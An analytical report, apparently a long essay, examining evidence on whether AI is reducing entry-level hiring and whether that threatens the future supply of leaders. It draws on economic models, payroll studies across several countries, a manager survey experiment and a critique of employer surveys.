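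The first term is the gain from machines doing the work better, and the second is the gain from more experts running teams. Both raise output immediately and then stay constant. The third term represents the loss from worse teaching. It equals one when t is zero and shrinks with every generation t, so the loss eventually exceeds the initial gain, however large that gain is.

### What the model's numbers depend on

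Ide illustrates this with N = 2.7, I = 1, m = 2, h = 1, θ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.5. These values show how the model behaves and are not estimates for any real economy. With them, the formula gives the following results.

| Periods since automation | Output compared with no extra automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | +68% |
| 1 | +41% |
| 2 | +19% |
| 3 | about the same |
| 4 | −16% |

Ide discounts future income by a factor of 0.96^10 per period, which suggests that a period is about ten years. If so, automation would make people better off for about thirty years and worse off afterwards, with annual growth falling from about 2.7% to 0.9%.

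The fall is this steep partly because the extra automation permanently removes 29% of the novices from each leading expert's team. If it removed only 10%, growth would fall to about 2.1% a year, which would still be a large loss over a working lifetime. The size of the effect also depends on θ, which is hard to measure for something like managerial judgement. If skills were bunched closely together, it would matter much less whom a novice learned from.

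Ide's explanation of why firms would automate anyway resembles the training spillover. Novices will accept lower pay to work for the best experts, but pay can't fall below zero and novices can't borrow against their later earnings. The best experts therefore receive only part of what their teaching is worth, so they ignore most of the later benefits of training a novice when deciding whether to use a machine instead. Automation can then reduce total income over time, provided people give enough weight to the future. With the illustrative values, the discounted sum of income is about 18% lower, even before subtracting the cost of the additional machines.

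Ide sees a sign of this in the low acceptance rates at elite firms, which are 0.6% at McKinsey and 1% at Boston Consulting Group. Junior investment bankers routinely work 100 hours a week or more, which is one way of accepting low pay in return for access to good mentors. Prestige could also explain much of this, and Ide acknowledges that the way firms screen applicants contributes to the low rates.

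Several changes to the assumptions weaken the result or reverse it:

- Automating tasks that teach novices nothing does no harm to learning.
- An expert with fewer novices may have more time for each, and so teach them better.
- AI that creates new work for novices raises growth, because the best experts then take on more of them.
- AI may save experts so much supervision time that they can run more projects.

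The last of these is probably the most important for consultancies and law firms. If AI cuts the number of novices on each project by 30% but lets a partner run 50% more projects, the partner ends up with 5% more novices. Ide thinks the evidence so far points the other way, and cites the fall in junior employment at firms that adopt AI. But that evidence does not show where the missing juniors went, which the model depends on.

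Ide acknowledges this gap. The direct evidence is press reports that graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Studies of other shocks suggest that a worse start can have lasting effects. Oyer, whom Ide cites, found that economists who entered the academic job market in a bad year started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. Arellano-Bover found that people in Spain whose first employer was large went on to earn more, apparently in part because they learned more there.

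For employers worried about leadership, the model's most useful implication is that the number of entry-level jobs can be a misleading measure, because it could stay the same while the firms that train people best stop hiring juniors. But in the model, the most productive experts are also the best teachers, which is doubtful because a brilliant boss can be too impatient to teach well. A smaller firm that gives graduates real responsibility in their first year might produce better managers than a famous one.

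### The business schools' warning

Business schools have a direct interest in this question because their graduates apply for entry-level jobs. CEMS, the Global Alliance in Management Education, had 33 business schools and 70 companies as members in late 2025, according to AACSB's *What Next-Level Skills Will Leaders Need by 2030?* (2025). In October 2026, CEMS published "The missing Rung? AI and the future of entry-level work". Rotterdam School of Management, a member school, announced the report on 2 October in *New report* (2026). The announcement's headline gives the report's main recommendation, that employers should not replace entry-level jobs with AI tools.

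CEMS has mostly studied leadership by asking people in its own network. It interviewed 20 corporate partners about the skills leaders will need by 2030. Its *Think First, Prompt Second* (2025) draws on interviews with executives, professors and former students about generative AI, including the risk of "cognitive offloading", or leaving one's thinking to the software. Such interviews can show how experienced managers believe they learned their jobs, but not how many juniors firms have stopped hiring or whether they will be short of managers later.

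Not every contributor shares the worry expressed in the October report. In *The job market changes but does not disappear*, Nell (2026) wrote that he had feared for about a year that AI would destroy many of the entry-level roles CEMS graduates go into, but was no longer worried. He is a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business and co-founded a start-up that builds AI automation for smaller companies. His business would benefit if employers felt relaxed about automation, much as the schools would benefit if employers kept hiring their graduates.

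The training spillover is also a problem for the recommendation. CEMS's member companies might all be better off if they all kept hiring beginners, but each would do even better if the others hired beginners and it recruited those people later. An appeal to employers' long-term interest works best on firms that expect to keep the people they train.

Hooijberg, who teaches at IMD, makes a similar case with an example from Nestlé. Its former chief executive Peter Brabeck-Letmathe started out selling ice cream in Vienna, where he learned how the weather affects demand and what happens when supplies fail. Hooijberg says this made Brabeck-Letmathe better at challenging colleagues' sales forecasts decades later. The example illustrates tacit knowledge well, but we can't tell from one successful career how many other ice-cream salesmen learned the same things and never became executives, or how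 many executives learned them some other way.

Hooijberg wants companies to design entry-level jobs around the leaders they will need, not only around the work that needs doing now. He suggests, for example, that a junior employee at a manufacturer could write a weekly sales report, which would involve analysing the data, spotting trends and explaining anything unusual. Talogy's respondents saw AI changing work the most in analytics and reporting. An employer who took this advice would often be paying a person to do something that software could do more cheaply, in the hope of getting a better manager in ten years.

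## Did AI cause the fall in junior hiring?

The cause of the fall affects how long it is likely to last, and so how much it could reduce the supply of leaders. If high interest rates are holding back junior hiring, it should recover when rates fall, and a dip of a few years would do limited damage. If AI is the main cause, junior hiring will probably stay low and could fall further as the technology improves.

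Economists can't observe how hiring would have changed since 2022 without AI, but they can work out where and when each explanation would produce a gap between AI-exposed occupations and the rest, then check whether the data match.

| Explanation | What it predicts for young workers |
|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | The gap shrinks among occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates, and stops widening some time after rates peak |
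| Over-hiring in technology | The gap disappears outside technology firms and computing jobs |
| Remote work | Jobs that people must do on site show no gap |
| A pandemic boom wearing off | The gap stops widening once exposed occupations return to their earlier position |
| AI | The gap survives all these comparisons, and grows as more firms use AI |

Several of these could be true at once, so a test may show that an explanation is incomplete without showing that it is wrong.

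### Checks on the payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran most of these tests in the August 2026 version of their study. For workers aged 22 to 25, they compared employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, then recalculated the gap after adjusting for other features of the occupations. Adjusting for remote work, for example, means comparing exposed and less-exposed occupations where remote work is about equally common. If remote work explained the gap, little of it should remain.

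| Adjusted for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote advertisements and degrees together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

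The estimates in the first four rows are all statistically significant. Those that adjust for degrees are not, by the usual 5% standard.

Adjusting for interest rates changed the result by two points at most. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates is based on the effects of rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the damage to technology, finance and professional services that Iscenko and Curto Millet have in mind. The timing is better evidence against their explanation, because the gap kept widening through mid-2026, well after rates had peaked.

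Over-hiring in technology is a weaker explanation. When the researchers left out computer occupations, the estimate for young workers hardly changed, and when they left out technology firms, it shrank only slightly. These results also count against a less familiar theory about tax. From 2022, American firms could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they spent the money, which may have discouraged them from hiring programmers. That rule can't easily explain a gap that remains when either computer occupations or technology firms are left out.

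Remote work can't be the whole explanation, because even among jobs that people can't do from home, employment of young people grew more slowly in those with high AI exposure than in less-exposed ones. The exposed jobs include bank tellers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists. But they aren't an ideal test of AI's effect, since online banking and ordinary office software were already replacing tellers and clerks before generative AI.

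Lambert and Schindler found that the effect of AI shrank sharply once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in juniors' share of new hires. They suspect the results differ because of the data. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and identified juniors by role, whereas the payroll study identified them by age. Nobody has yet shown which approach is more accurate.

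The remote work and AI explanations may also overlap, because remote work might have reduced junior hiring partly by making AI easier to use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. A firm whose staff already exchange work as files and messages can pass some of it to software without reorganising much.

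The result held when the researchers scored AI exposure in five other ways, one of them based on people's conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10% to 13% on each measure, while it grew in the least exposed groups.

In earlier checks, from February 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls for other possible causes and found no notable decline among entry-level workers until 2024, according to SIEPR. This partly answers the objection that the AI of late 2022 could not have replaced anyone, since by 2024 the systems were much better and more firms used them. But it also suggests that other forces caused much of the fall before 2024, which is included in the 19%. The 2024 start is also hard to reconcile with Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that junior employment at firms adopting AI began to drop in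 early 2023.

### Education, earlier trends and national surveys

Only the adjustment for education makes a large difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of workers with degrees, the gap shrinks by about half in the firms followed since 2018 and by more than two-thirds in those followed since 2021.

Something else, such as the pandemic's disruption of schools and universities, may have hurt young graduates, and AI-exposed occupations may have suffered because they employ so many of them. Or employing many graduates may be part of what makes an occupation vulnerable to AI, since degrees mostly teach codified knowledge. In that case, adjusting for education would remove some of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They treat the figures with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range, which is 9 to 18 points for their main sample.

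Researchers can't compare graduate jobs that are highly exposed to AI with graduate jobs that are barely exposed, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. They can compare occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees. Among these, employment of young people fell in the most exposed occupations and rose in the least exposed, and the divergence extended to workers aged up to 30. A problem specific to graduates would not produce this pattern, so I would give it more weight than the adjusted figures, which depend on comparing rather different jobs.

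The gap was also changing before ChatGPT. Office work survived the lockdowns better than most work, and by mid-2020 young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, compared with 2018–19. That lead was gone by November 2022, and by June 2026 relative employment had fallen roughly another 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a fading pandemic boom should have stopped at the old level, but the decline continued for more than three years after reaching it.

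That is a good argument against the boom as the whole cause, but the speed of the decline gives less support to the AI explanation. The exposed occupations lost a little over 5 points a year between mid-2020 and ChatGPT's release and a little under 5 points a year afterwards, so on average the decline did not speed up when generative AI arrived. AI could have become the main cause as the boom faded, but so could some other lasting change in the demand for young office workers.

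The gap is also much larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

The two sources show similar gaps in white-collar industries (professional, information and financial services), at 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 points in the survey. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where young people in exposed occupations fell behind by 7.4 points in the ADP data but moved ahead by 24.5 points in the survey. The Census Bureau changed its population estimates in 2024 to count immigration better, which may explain some of the difference. Counting respondents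 without the Bureau's weights widens the survey's overall gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points.

ADP's clients in the study are also larger than the average American firm and employ more people in occupations exposed to AI. Some of the jobs missing from their payrolls may have moved to smaller firms or start-ups outside the sample. The 19% therefore shouldn't be applied to the whole US economy, though the evidence for a large gap in banking, consulting and software looks fairly strong. These industries hire many graduates, expecting to promote some of them.

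Government records offer some further support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 Census Bureau working paper in which Lee Tucker found a consistent pattern by age and industry and only a limited role for interest rates. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) announced their revised study in a post, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, where they wrote that they could not yet say definitively whether AI was causing the changes and did not regard any single study as definitive.

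### Evidence from other countries

Studies from abroad help rule out causes specific to the United States, such as its tax rules. They are less useful for separating the effect of AI from the effects of interest rates or remote work, because European central banks also raised rates in 2022 and European offices also closed in 2020.

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues compared occupations in France by how easily generative AI can perform or assist with their tasks, in *Generative AI*, a post published by the Banque de France in October 2026. They found that since the end of 2022, hiring of young people on permanent contracts has fallen more in occupations where AI can more easily do or help with the work. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

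Actu Alt Plus' *L’IA va-t-elle supprimer des emplois ?* (2026) put the fall in junior hiring at 28% in the most exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. If both figures cover the same jobs, employers in those occupations used to hire roughly 270,000 young people a year on permanent contracts.

The 28% measures people starting jobs and the American 19% measures people who have them, so the two figures aren't comparable. Bergeaud and colleagues found that fewer contracts were ending as well, so the number of young people in work may have fallen by much less than 28%. Some employers might also have offered temporary contracts instead of permanent ones. Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found reduced hiring without a rise in departures in the United States. Gizmodo reported a similar conclusion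 from the Irish government, that AI had changed hiring more than it had displaced existing workers.

The French results also make it hard to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported that the more people can do a job remotely, the easier it is to automate. Either AI or remote work would therefore be expected to reduce hiring for such jobs. This overlap doesn't support the headline's claim that remote workers are the first to be replaced by AI.

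Klein Teeselink (2025), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, compared UK firms and occupations before and after ChatGPT's release, using data from 2021 to 2025. He discussed his method in an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. He scored each occupation's exposure to AI much as the Stanford study did, and gave each firm the average score of its staff. More and less exposed firms followed similar paths until ChatGPT's release, then gradually separated. The more exposed firms hired fewer people, paid lower salaries and employed fewer juniors in particular.

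The British evidence is cleaner than the American payroll data in that exposed and less-exposed firms followed similar paths beforehand. But the effects appeared mostly in high-wage industries and occupations, while exposed and less-exposed firms in low-wage industries continued to behave alike. High-wage office jobs are also the ones most often done from home, so this pattern is again consistent with remote work.

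Klein Teeselink is cautious about the mechanism too. He told Singh that firms might be hiring less because they don't know whether they will need the staff in a few years, rather than because AI has already taken over the work. Hosseini and Lichtinger gave a similar explanation for the early fall at American firms.

The Swedish evidence is mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* cites work by Lodefalk and colleagues (2026) as showing a decline in employment or hiring among young people in occupations highly exposed to AI. But the ProMarket analysis of Swedish job advertisements attributed little of the fall in vacancies to ChatGPT. Both could be right if a weak economy reduced the number of vacancies and employers then filled more of the remaining ones with experienced people.

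In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) studied workers' actual use of AI rather than their exposure to it, linking data on which workers had adopted AI to the firms that employed them. SIEPR reports that adoption changed workers' tasks and how they spent their time, but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. This is strong evidence against large early effects on people who already have jobs. It is weaker evidence about beginners, because people a firm never hired can't appear among its AI users, and because the study dates from 2025, when the tools were less capable.

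*Will AI Replace Juniors?* also cites two studies that give less support to the AI explanation. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues (2026) found that employment of people aged 20 to 29 was somewhat lower in exposed occupations, but the difference was not significant after they allowed for remote work and the recession, which they consider the main cause. Across 110 economies, Ando and colleagues (2026) found that job advertisements for exposed occupations fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones.

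Most of the studies that report a fall for young workers sort jobs by what AI could do, whereas the Danish study looked at who uses AI and found no effect on employment. Bergeaud and colleagues drew on both approaches. They found that total employment at French firms reporting intensive AI use did not differ significantly from that at other firms, even though hiring of young people had fallen in exposed occupations. Both results can hold because young workers are a small part of most firms. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, so a firm with that share could cut their number by 11% and reduce its total staff by only about 1%.

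### Would managers choose AI over a beginner?

Employment records don't show why managers leave vacancies unfilled. To study this, Vincent Rost and Fabian Stephany ran an experiment for *Will AI Replace Juniors?* in a business survey by ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim. They sent questionnaires to 11,748 German firms and analysed answers from 1,435, 54% of them in information and knowledge-intensive services and the rest in manufacturing. In an earlier round of the survey, 73% of respondents were chief executives or board members, so most of the answers probably came from people who decide on hiring.

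Each manager had to imagine that the company needed extra capacity, over the long term, for work that entry-level staff typically do. The researchers had randomly divided the firms into two groups, which received different descriptions of the work:

- 730 managers read about standardised, clearly structured tasks, such as maintaining data, simple research and recurring customer enquiries.
- 705 managers read about tasks that need professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, such as interpreting information or preparing recommendations for individual clients.

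All the managers then rated how likely their company would be to use AI for these tasks instead of hiring another entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). On average, they leaned slightly towards AI for standardised tasks (3.2) and slightly towards hiring a person for complex tasks, which scored about half a point lower. The difference was 0.54 points after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as industry, firm size and previous use of AI.

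Because the managers were randomly assigned a description to read, the difference in the tasks almost certainly caused the difference in their answers. The effect did not differ significantly between large and small firms, between the two sectors, or between heavy and light users of AI. Managers also rated human checking of AI's work as more important for complex tasks, but only by 0.15 points, since they already rated it at 4.3 out of 5 for standardised ones.

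The experiment helps to explain why AI might reduce junior hiring. Managers distinguished between kinds of junior work, as they would if they saw AI as a replacement for a beginner on routine tasks. If firms needed fewer juniors only because AI makes each one faster, the type of task should have mattered little. The result also gives some support to the redesign view, because a junior job built around judgement seems more likely to go to a person.

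Rost and Stephany's study is much weaker evidence that AI has already reduced hiring. The managers faced an imaginary decision with no salaries, software costs or actual applicants, and their stated preference of 3.2 on a five-point scale does not suggest they were eager to replace anyone. The study also left "AI applications" undefined, so one manager may have pictured a chatbot and another a system that handles whole cases. Large firms were over-represented in the sample.

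Before reading about the tasks, the managers said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years. For entry-level staff, 31% expected a decrease, 5.5% an increase and 63% no effect. For experienced staff, 25% expected a decrease and 10% an increase, contrary to Rost and Stephany's prediction that AI would raise demand for them.

Firms with falling revenue were also more likely to expect AI to reduce their entry-level hiring. Of those whose revenue was falling and expected to keep falling, 42% thought it would, compared with 28.5% of firms with steadier or mixed revenue. Struggling firms may turn to AI to save money, or may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A weak economy and AI could therefore both contribute to a firm's decision not to fill a job, and dividing the effect between them would be partly arbitrary.

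### How a 19% gap can leave unemployment unchanged

The payroll data show a widening gap, but Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026. Both can be true, as a hypothetical group of 1,000 young graduates shows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Working in AI-exposed occupations | 500 | 445 |
| Working in less-exposed occupations | 400 | 440 |
| In further study and not looking for work | 60 | 75 |
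| Unemployed | 40 | 40 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.3% | 4.3% |

Employment in exposed occupations has fallen by 11% and employment in the others has grown by 10%. The gap is:

1 − (445/500) ÷ (440/400) = 0.19, or 19%

There are 55 fewer graduates in exposed occupations. In effect, 40 of them have taken other jobs and 15 have stayed in education, so the number of unemployed graduates is still 40. The unemployment rate counts only people who are working or looking for work. That group shrinks from 940 to 925, so the rate stays at about 4.3%.

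Fairlie and Wu's sample excludes people still enrolled in education, so the 15 extra students would not appear in it. Their broader measure, which adds people who want a job but aren't searching, would miss these students for the same reason.

The 40 who took other jobs could also affect Fairlie and Wu's comparison of graduates with young people without degrees. If some of the 40 took jobs in shops or care homes that would otherwise have gone to young people without degrees, unemployment in that group would rise and graduates would look better off by contrast. The comparison with older graduates avoids most of this problem.

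The example shows only that the two findings can both be true. If it describes what has happened, other surveys should show more young graduates staying on for further degrees or working in jobs that don't require a degree. A simpler possibility is that the gap is much smaller nationally than in the ADP data, as the American Community Survey suggests. A smaller gap would have had little effect on unemployment.

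The 55 missing recruits could matter to employers worried about leadership, even though unemployment is unchanged. A graduate who manages a shop may learn a lot about leading people, but won't be ready to run an audit department in ten years. The 15 students might still enter the profession a year or two late, if employers are hiring when they finish.

### The data that would settle it

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data for checking how far their results generalise would be frequent records of everyone's employment, including age and occupation. Researchers could then see whether the missing junior jobs had moved to firms outside ADP's sample. To find out whether AI was responsible, they would also need to know when each firm began using AI, for which tasks, and whether AI did the work itself or assisted staff.

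Linking each firm's survey answers about AI use to its hiring by age and occupation would allow a much better test than exposure scores can. Some of the data already exist. ADP has the payroll records, though not in a form that the Stanford researchers can match to firms' AI use. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, which asked how intensively they used AI. It found that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI.

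SIEPR cites a study by Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) that used spending records from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. Employment at firms that bought AI tools for their staff grew by 10% over the following two years, mostly because of the firms that spent the most per employee. But Ramp's clients are disproportionately technology firms, and the 10% covers workers of all ages.

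Even perfect records would not be enough to isolate AI's effect on hiring, because firms choose when to adopt it. A firm that has just won several large clients might buy AI tools and hire graduates in the same month, while a firm in trouble might buy the same tools to avoid hiring. If firms stopped recruiting in anticipation of AI, before they adopted it, the effect of adoption would also look smaller than it was.

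A large employer could avoid much of this by giving AI tools to randomly chosen offices first and comparing how many graduates each office hired over the next two or three years. The offices would need to control their own recruitment, since a hiring freeze ordered by headquarters would affect them all equally. Offices without the tools would also need to believe they might never get them, or they might cut graduate hiring in advance.

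## Do employers' statements match their hiring?

Employers should know whether AI is the reason they left a junior post unfilled, so several organisations have asked them. The answers vary widely. In June 2026, *Gen Z's hiring hell is real* (Fore, 2026) reported that one in three employers were replacing entry-level roles with AI. Two months earlier, *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) had reached a different conclusion from a study of only 30 employers.

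Five surveys supply many of the figures in the talk of a crisis:

- Gartner (2026), a business research firm, announced in July that AI automation was reducing some entry-level hiring at nearly a quarter of organisations.
- Kreacic, Romeo and colleagues (2026), in *The CEO Agenda 2026*, found chief executives turning away from junior roles. The consultancy Oliver Wyman's research arm ran the survey with the New York Stock Exchange.
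- Resume.org, a site for building CVs, asked US business leaders about hiring freezes, and its results appear in Canadian HR Reporter's *Trouble looms as nearly half of employers will soon stop hiring* (2026).
- Korn Ferry (2025), a recruitment and consulting firm, asked about plans to replace roles with AI.
- Avature (2026), which sells recruiting software, asked HR staff what they expected AI to do to junior hiring.

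Three other sources are less alarming. Strada, an American non-profit concerned with education and work, published *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era* (2026). ResumeTemplates.com, a business related to Resume.org, published *The Class of 2026 Hiring Report* (2026). The US National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE, 2026) asks employers how many graduates they expect to hire.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What the figure measures | Result |
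|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 110 heads of HR, last quarter of 2025 | At least one business leader in the organisation has stopped entry-level hiring because of AI | 22% |
| Kreacic and colleagues | 415 chief executives, January to March 2026 | Expect to shift away from junior roles within one to two years | 43% (17% in 2025) |
| Resume.org | 933 US business leaders, February 2026 | Company has frozen entry-level hiring because of AI | 21% |
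| Korn Ferry | 1,674 talent leaders and 230 of its own experts, published October 2025 | Plan to replace entry-level roles with AI | 37%, probably of a subset |
| Avature | Over 180 HR and recruitment staff, September to November 2025 | Expect AI to reduce entry-level hiring significantly | 76% of those already concerned |
| Strada | 1,498 US executives and senior talent leaders, March 2026 | AI reduced the organisation's entry-level hiring in 2025 | 13% (47% said AI increased it) |
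| *The Class of 2026 Hiring Report* | 1,000 US hiring managers, May 2026 | Will hire no graduates from the class of 2026 | 5% (another 18% will hire fewer) |
| NACE | 185 employers, February to March 2026 | Expected change in graduate hiring | +5.6% |

### Why the results range so widely

Much of the range comes from differences in the questions people were asked. Kreacic and colleagues asked chief executives how they expected their "workforce pyramid shape (seniority mix)" to evolve over the next one to two years. The question does not mention AI, and it concerns the proportion of junior staff, not the number. A firm could grow from 300 juniors among 1,000 employees to 308 among 1,100, and its chief executive could truthfully report a shift away from junior roles. In most firms the number of juniors would probably fall too, since 74% of the chief executives expected to hold headcount flat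 or cut it.

Gartner's figure covers hiring that has already stopped, but it may have stopped in only one part of the organisation. A bank where one back-office manager no longer recruits juniors counts the same as a bank that has closed its graduate scheme. The 22% is also about 24 people, and even with a random sample the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way.

Two of the highest figures apply only to some of the respondents. Korn Ferry announced that 43% of companies planned to replace roles with AI, "targeting" operations and the back office (58%) and entry-level jobs (37%). Since 58% is more than 43%, the last two figures are probably shares of the companies that planned to replace anyone. In that case:

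0.43 × 0.37 = 0.16

That would mean about 16% of companies planned to replace entry-level roles. The trade site CIO Dive repeated the figures without explaining how they fit together.

Avature's figure of 76% expecting a significant cut covers only respondents who were concerned about AI's effect on early-career jobs. If half the sample had been concerned, and nobody else expected a significant cut, the figure for everyone would be 38%. HRMorning's *How AI Created the ‘Entry-Level Squeeze’* attributed the view to 76% of HR professionals. Avature's respondents were much less worried about total employment at their own companies over the next 12 months. According to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Most concerned employers fear AI will gut entry-level jobs*, 19% expected AI to reduce it, 16% expected an increase and 35% expected no noticeable effect.

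The less alarming surveys have the opposite problem, because they are unlikely to include employers that have stopped hiring beginners altogether. Strada questioned only organisations that hire entry-level staff, ResumeTemplates.com questioned managers responsible for entry-level hiring, and most of NACE's respondents are members of an association for graduate recruitment.

Strada's results also count employers, not jobs. Strada weighted the answers to represent US employers with at least five staff, according to Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's *Research* (2026), and most such employers are small. Suppose nine small firms each hire one more junior than last year and one large firm hires 50 fewer. Then 90% of the employers would report an increase, even though together they hired 41 fewer juniors.

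### How often employers blame AI

Employers that are cutting back seldom name AI as the main reason. In Strada's survey, 33% of those that expected something to reduce their entry-level hiring in 2026 thought economic or market conditions would matter most, and 16% named AI. In NACE's *2026 job outlook*, 15 of the 19 employers asked why they were cutting graduate hiring cited a reduction in business needs or projects, and three cited AI replacing entry-level jobs. NACE's sample is tiny, but its results are consistent with those from Strada's larger one.

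In autumn 2025, NACE also asked employers whether they were replacing entry-level jobs with AI. Quartz's *This could be the worst job market for new college grads* reported that about 60% were not and 25% were unsure, which leaves around 15% for all other answers. That is close to the 16% implied by Korn Ferry's figures and the 13% in Strada's survey who thought AI had reduced their hiring. The three questions differ, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, roughly one employer in seven seems more believable than one in three, at least for late 2025 and early 2026.

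Respondents may not know whether AI has reduced their hiring. If a team uses AI to get through more work and its manager then doesn't ask for a trainee, head office may record only that business needs have fallen. By contrast, a company with poor sales has a reason to blame AI for reduced hiring, because investors would rather hear about AI than about lost customers.

### Sponsors and careless answers

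Most of the sponsors sell something related to the problem, such as CV help, which people are more likely to pay for when they're worried about finding work. Korn Ferry runs recruitment for other companies. Its *TA Trends 2026* (2025) warns that cutting entry-level jobs now will lead to a "pipeline crisis" later, and advises employers to invest in early-career staff. Gartner sells advice to the HR chiefs it surveys. NACE's members include university careers offices and graduate recruiters, who benefit if students and employers keep trusting campus recruitment, so the sponsors' interests don't all favour gloomy results.

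The two CV businesses' conflicting results show how unreliable a single survey can be. In February, 21% of Resume.org's respondents reported a freeze on entry-level hiring because of AI, and 36% expected to have one by the end of the year. Three months later, only 5% of ResumeTemplates.com's respondents planned to hire no new graduates, while 48% planned to hire about as many as last year and 17% planned to hire more. The samples differ, and not every entry-level recruit is a graduate, but these differences hardly seem enough to explain the gap.

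The May answers are also hard to reconcile. The report states that 27% of hiring managers had moved their entry-level hiring budget fully into AI tools. Only 5% planned to hire no graduates and 12% were undecided, so at least 10% had apparently moved the whole budget and still planned to hire graduates. Some may have had other money for hiring. Others probably answered imprecisely, as is common in long online questionnaires.

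About a third of Resume.org's respondents expected AI to have eliminated some entry-level roles by the end of 2026, while 24% expected it to have eliminated some mid-level roles and 26% some senior ones. The seven-point gap between entry-level and senior roles gives only modest support to the idea that AI mainly threatens beginners, though news coverage focused on entry-level jobs.

### Advertising, law and accounting

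Executives who report what their own firm has done give better evidence than people who comment on the market, but they are harder to find. Canadian HR Reporter quotes one, MedMart chief executive David Fesman, who said his company had used AI to eliminate data-entry positions and spent the savings on someone more experienced. This is almost exactly the change Hosseini and Lichtinger described, but it happened at one company, and the number of jobs is not stated. IBM was also speaking about its own staff when it promised to triple entry-level hiring, but it gave no job numbers either.

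AdNews' *Recruiters warn of pipeline collapse as adland culls juniors* (2026) reported that entry-level jobs make up just 1% of Australia's digital advertising and advertising technology workforce. The figure comes from a 2026 talent review by the trade body IAB Australia.

A rough calculation shows how low this is. If everyone joins an industry through an entry-level job, the share of staff in such jobs should settle at:

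years spent in an entry-level job ÷ average years spent in the industry

If people spent one year of a 15-year career in an entry-level job, the entry-level share would be about 7%. A share of 1% would require 100-year careers. So the industry must be shrinking, bringing in people trained elsewhere, or using "entry-level" for only a few of the jobs that newcomers take. AdNews gives no earlier figure for comparison.

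Justin Randles, director of the recruitment firm Mercury Talent, told AdNews that five years ago graduates could start as sales coordinators or editorial assistants, but that people aged 26 or 27 with three or four years' experience increasingly hold those jobs. If he is right, counts of jobs labelled entry-level could overstate the openings for true beginners.

Marie Galinsky of Tribe Talent, another recruiter in the article, said AI had automated some of the process-driven work that gave juniors their first experience, and that smaller, busier teams had less time to train anyone. Jimmy Sutton-Hill of Aquent Australia blamed a surplus of experienced candidates, whom employers can hire for a similar salary and regard as less risky. Charlotte Flood of No Sunday Blues still saw medium-sized independent agencies hiring juniors consistently. All four recruiters were describing their clients'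 market. They see requests from many employers, but might never hear from an agency that recruits juniors directly from universities.

In law, public comments have mostly been about learning. Human Resources Director's *AI is quietly killing the job that made you a leader* (2026) quotes Cilla Robinson, a partner at the Australian firm Mallesons, on senior lawyers' anxiety that juniors are handing their thinking to Harvey, an AI tool for legal work. She also described a conflict between clients who want AI's speed and firms that need time to develop juniors. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, asked how anyone would become expert enough in contract law to check an AI's drafts without having drafted contracts themselves. He suggested that some firms may have to pay people to do work that software could do more efficiently.

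Robinson spoke from inside the profession, but neither she nor Walsh said that Mallesons or any other firm had hired fewer graduates. Their remarks are about what junior lawyers learn, and a law firm could have this problem even if it hired its usual number of trainees.

More figures are available for accounting, though few are counts of recruits. *Graduates apply for school-leavers jobs as hiring dries up* (Brooks, 2026), a student newspaper article, linked AI to falls of 44% in UK graduate and entry-level jobs in accounting and 62% in human resources. Brooks wrote in October 2026, but the Telegraph report she links to for AI's effect on openings dates from June 2025, so the falls probably describe the market more than a year earlier.

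KPMG has asked whether organisations that offer younger workers fewer ways in are moving from training their own staff to hiring people trained elsewhere, and whether this could limit their future "bench strength". It was discussing hiring demand across the market, not its own graduate intake. PwC's reported plan to have almost a third fewer entry-level associates in the US by 2028 is more informative because it concerns its own staff. But the plan could change, and it doesn't show how many graduates any of the large accounting firms took on this year.

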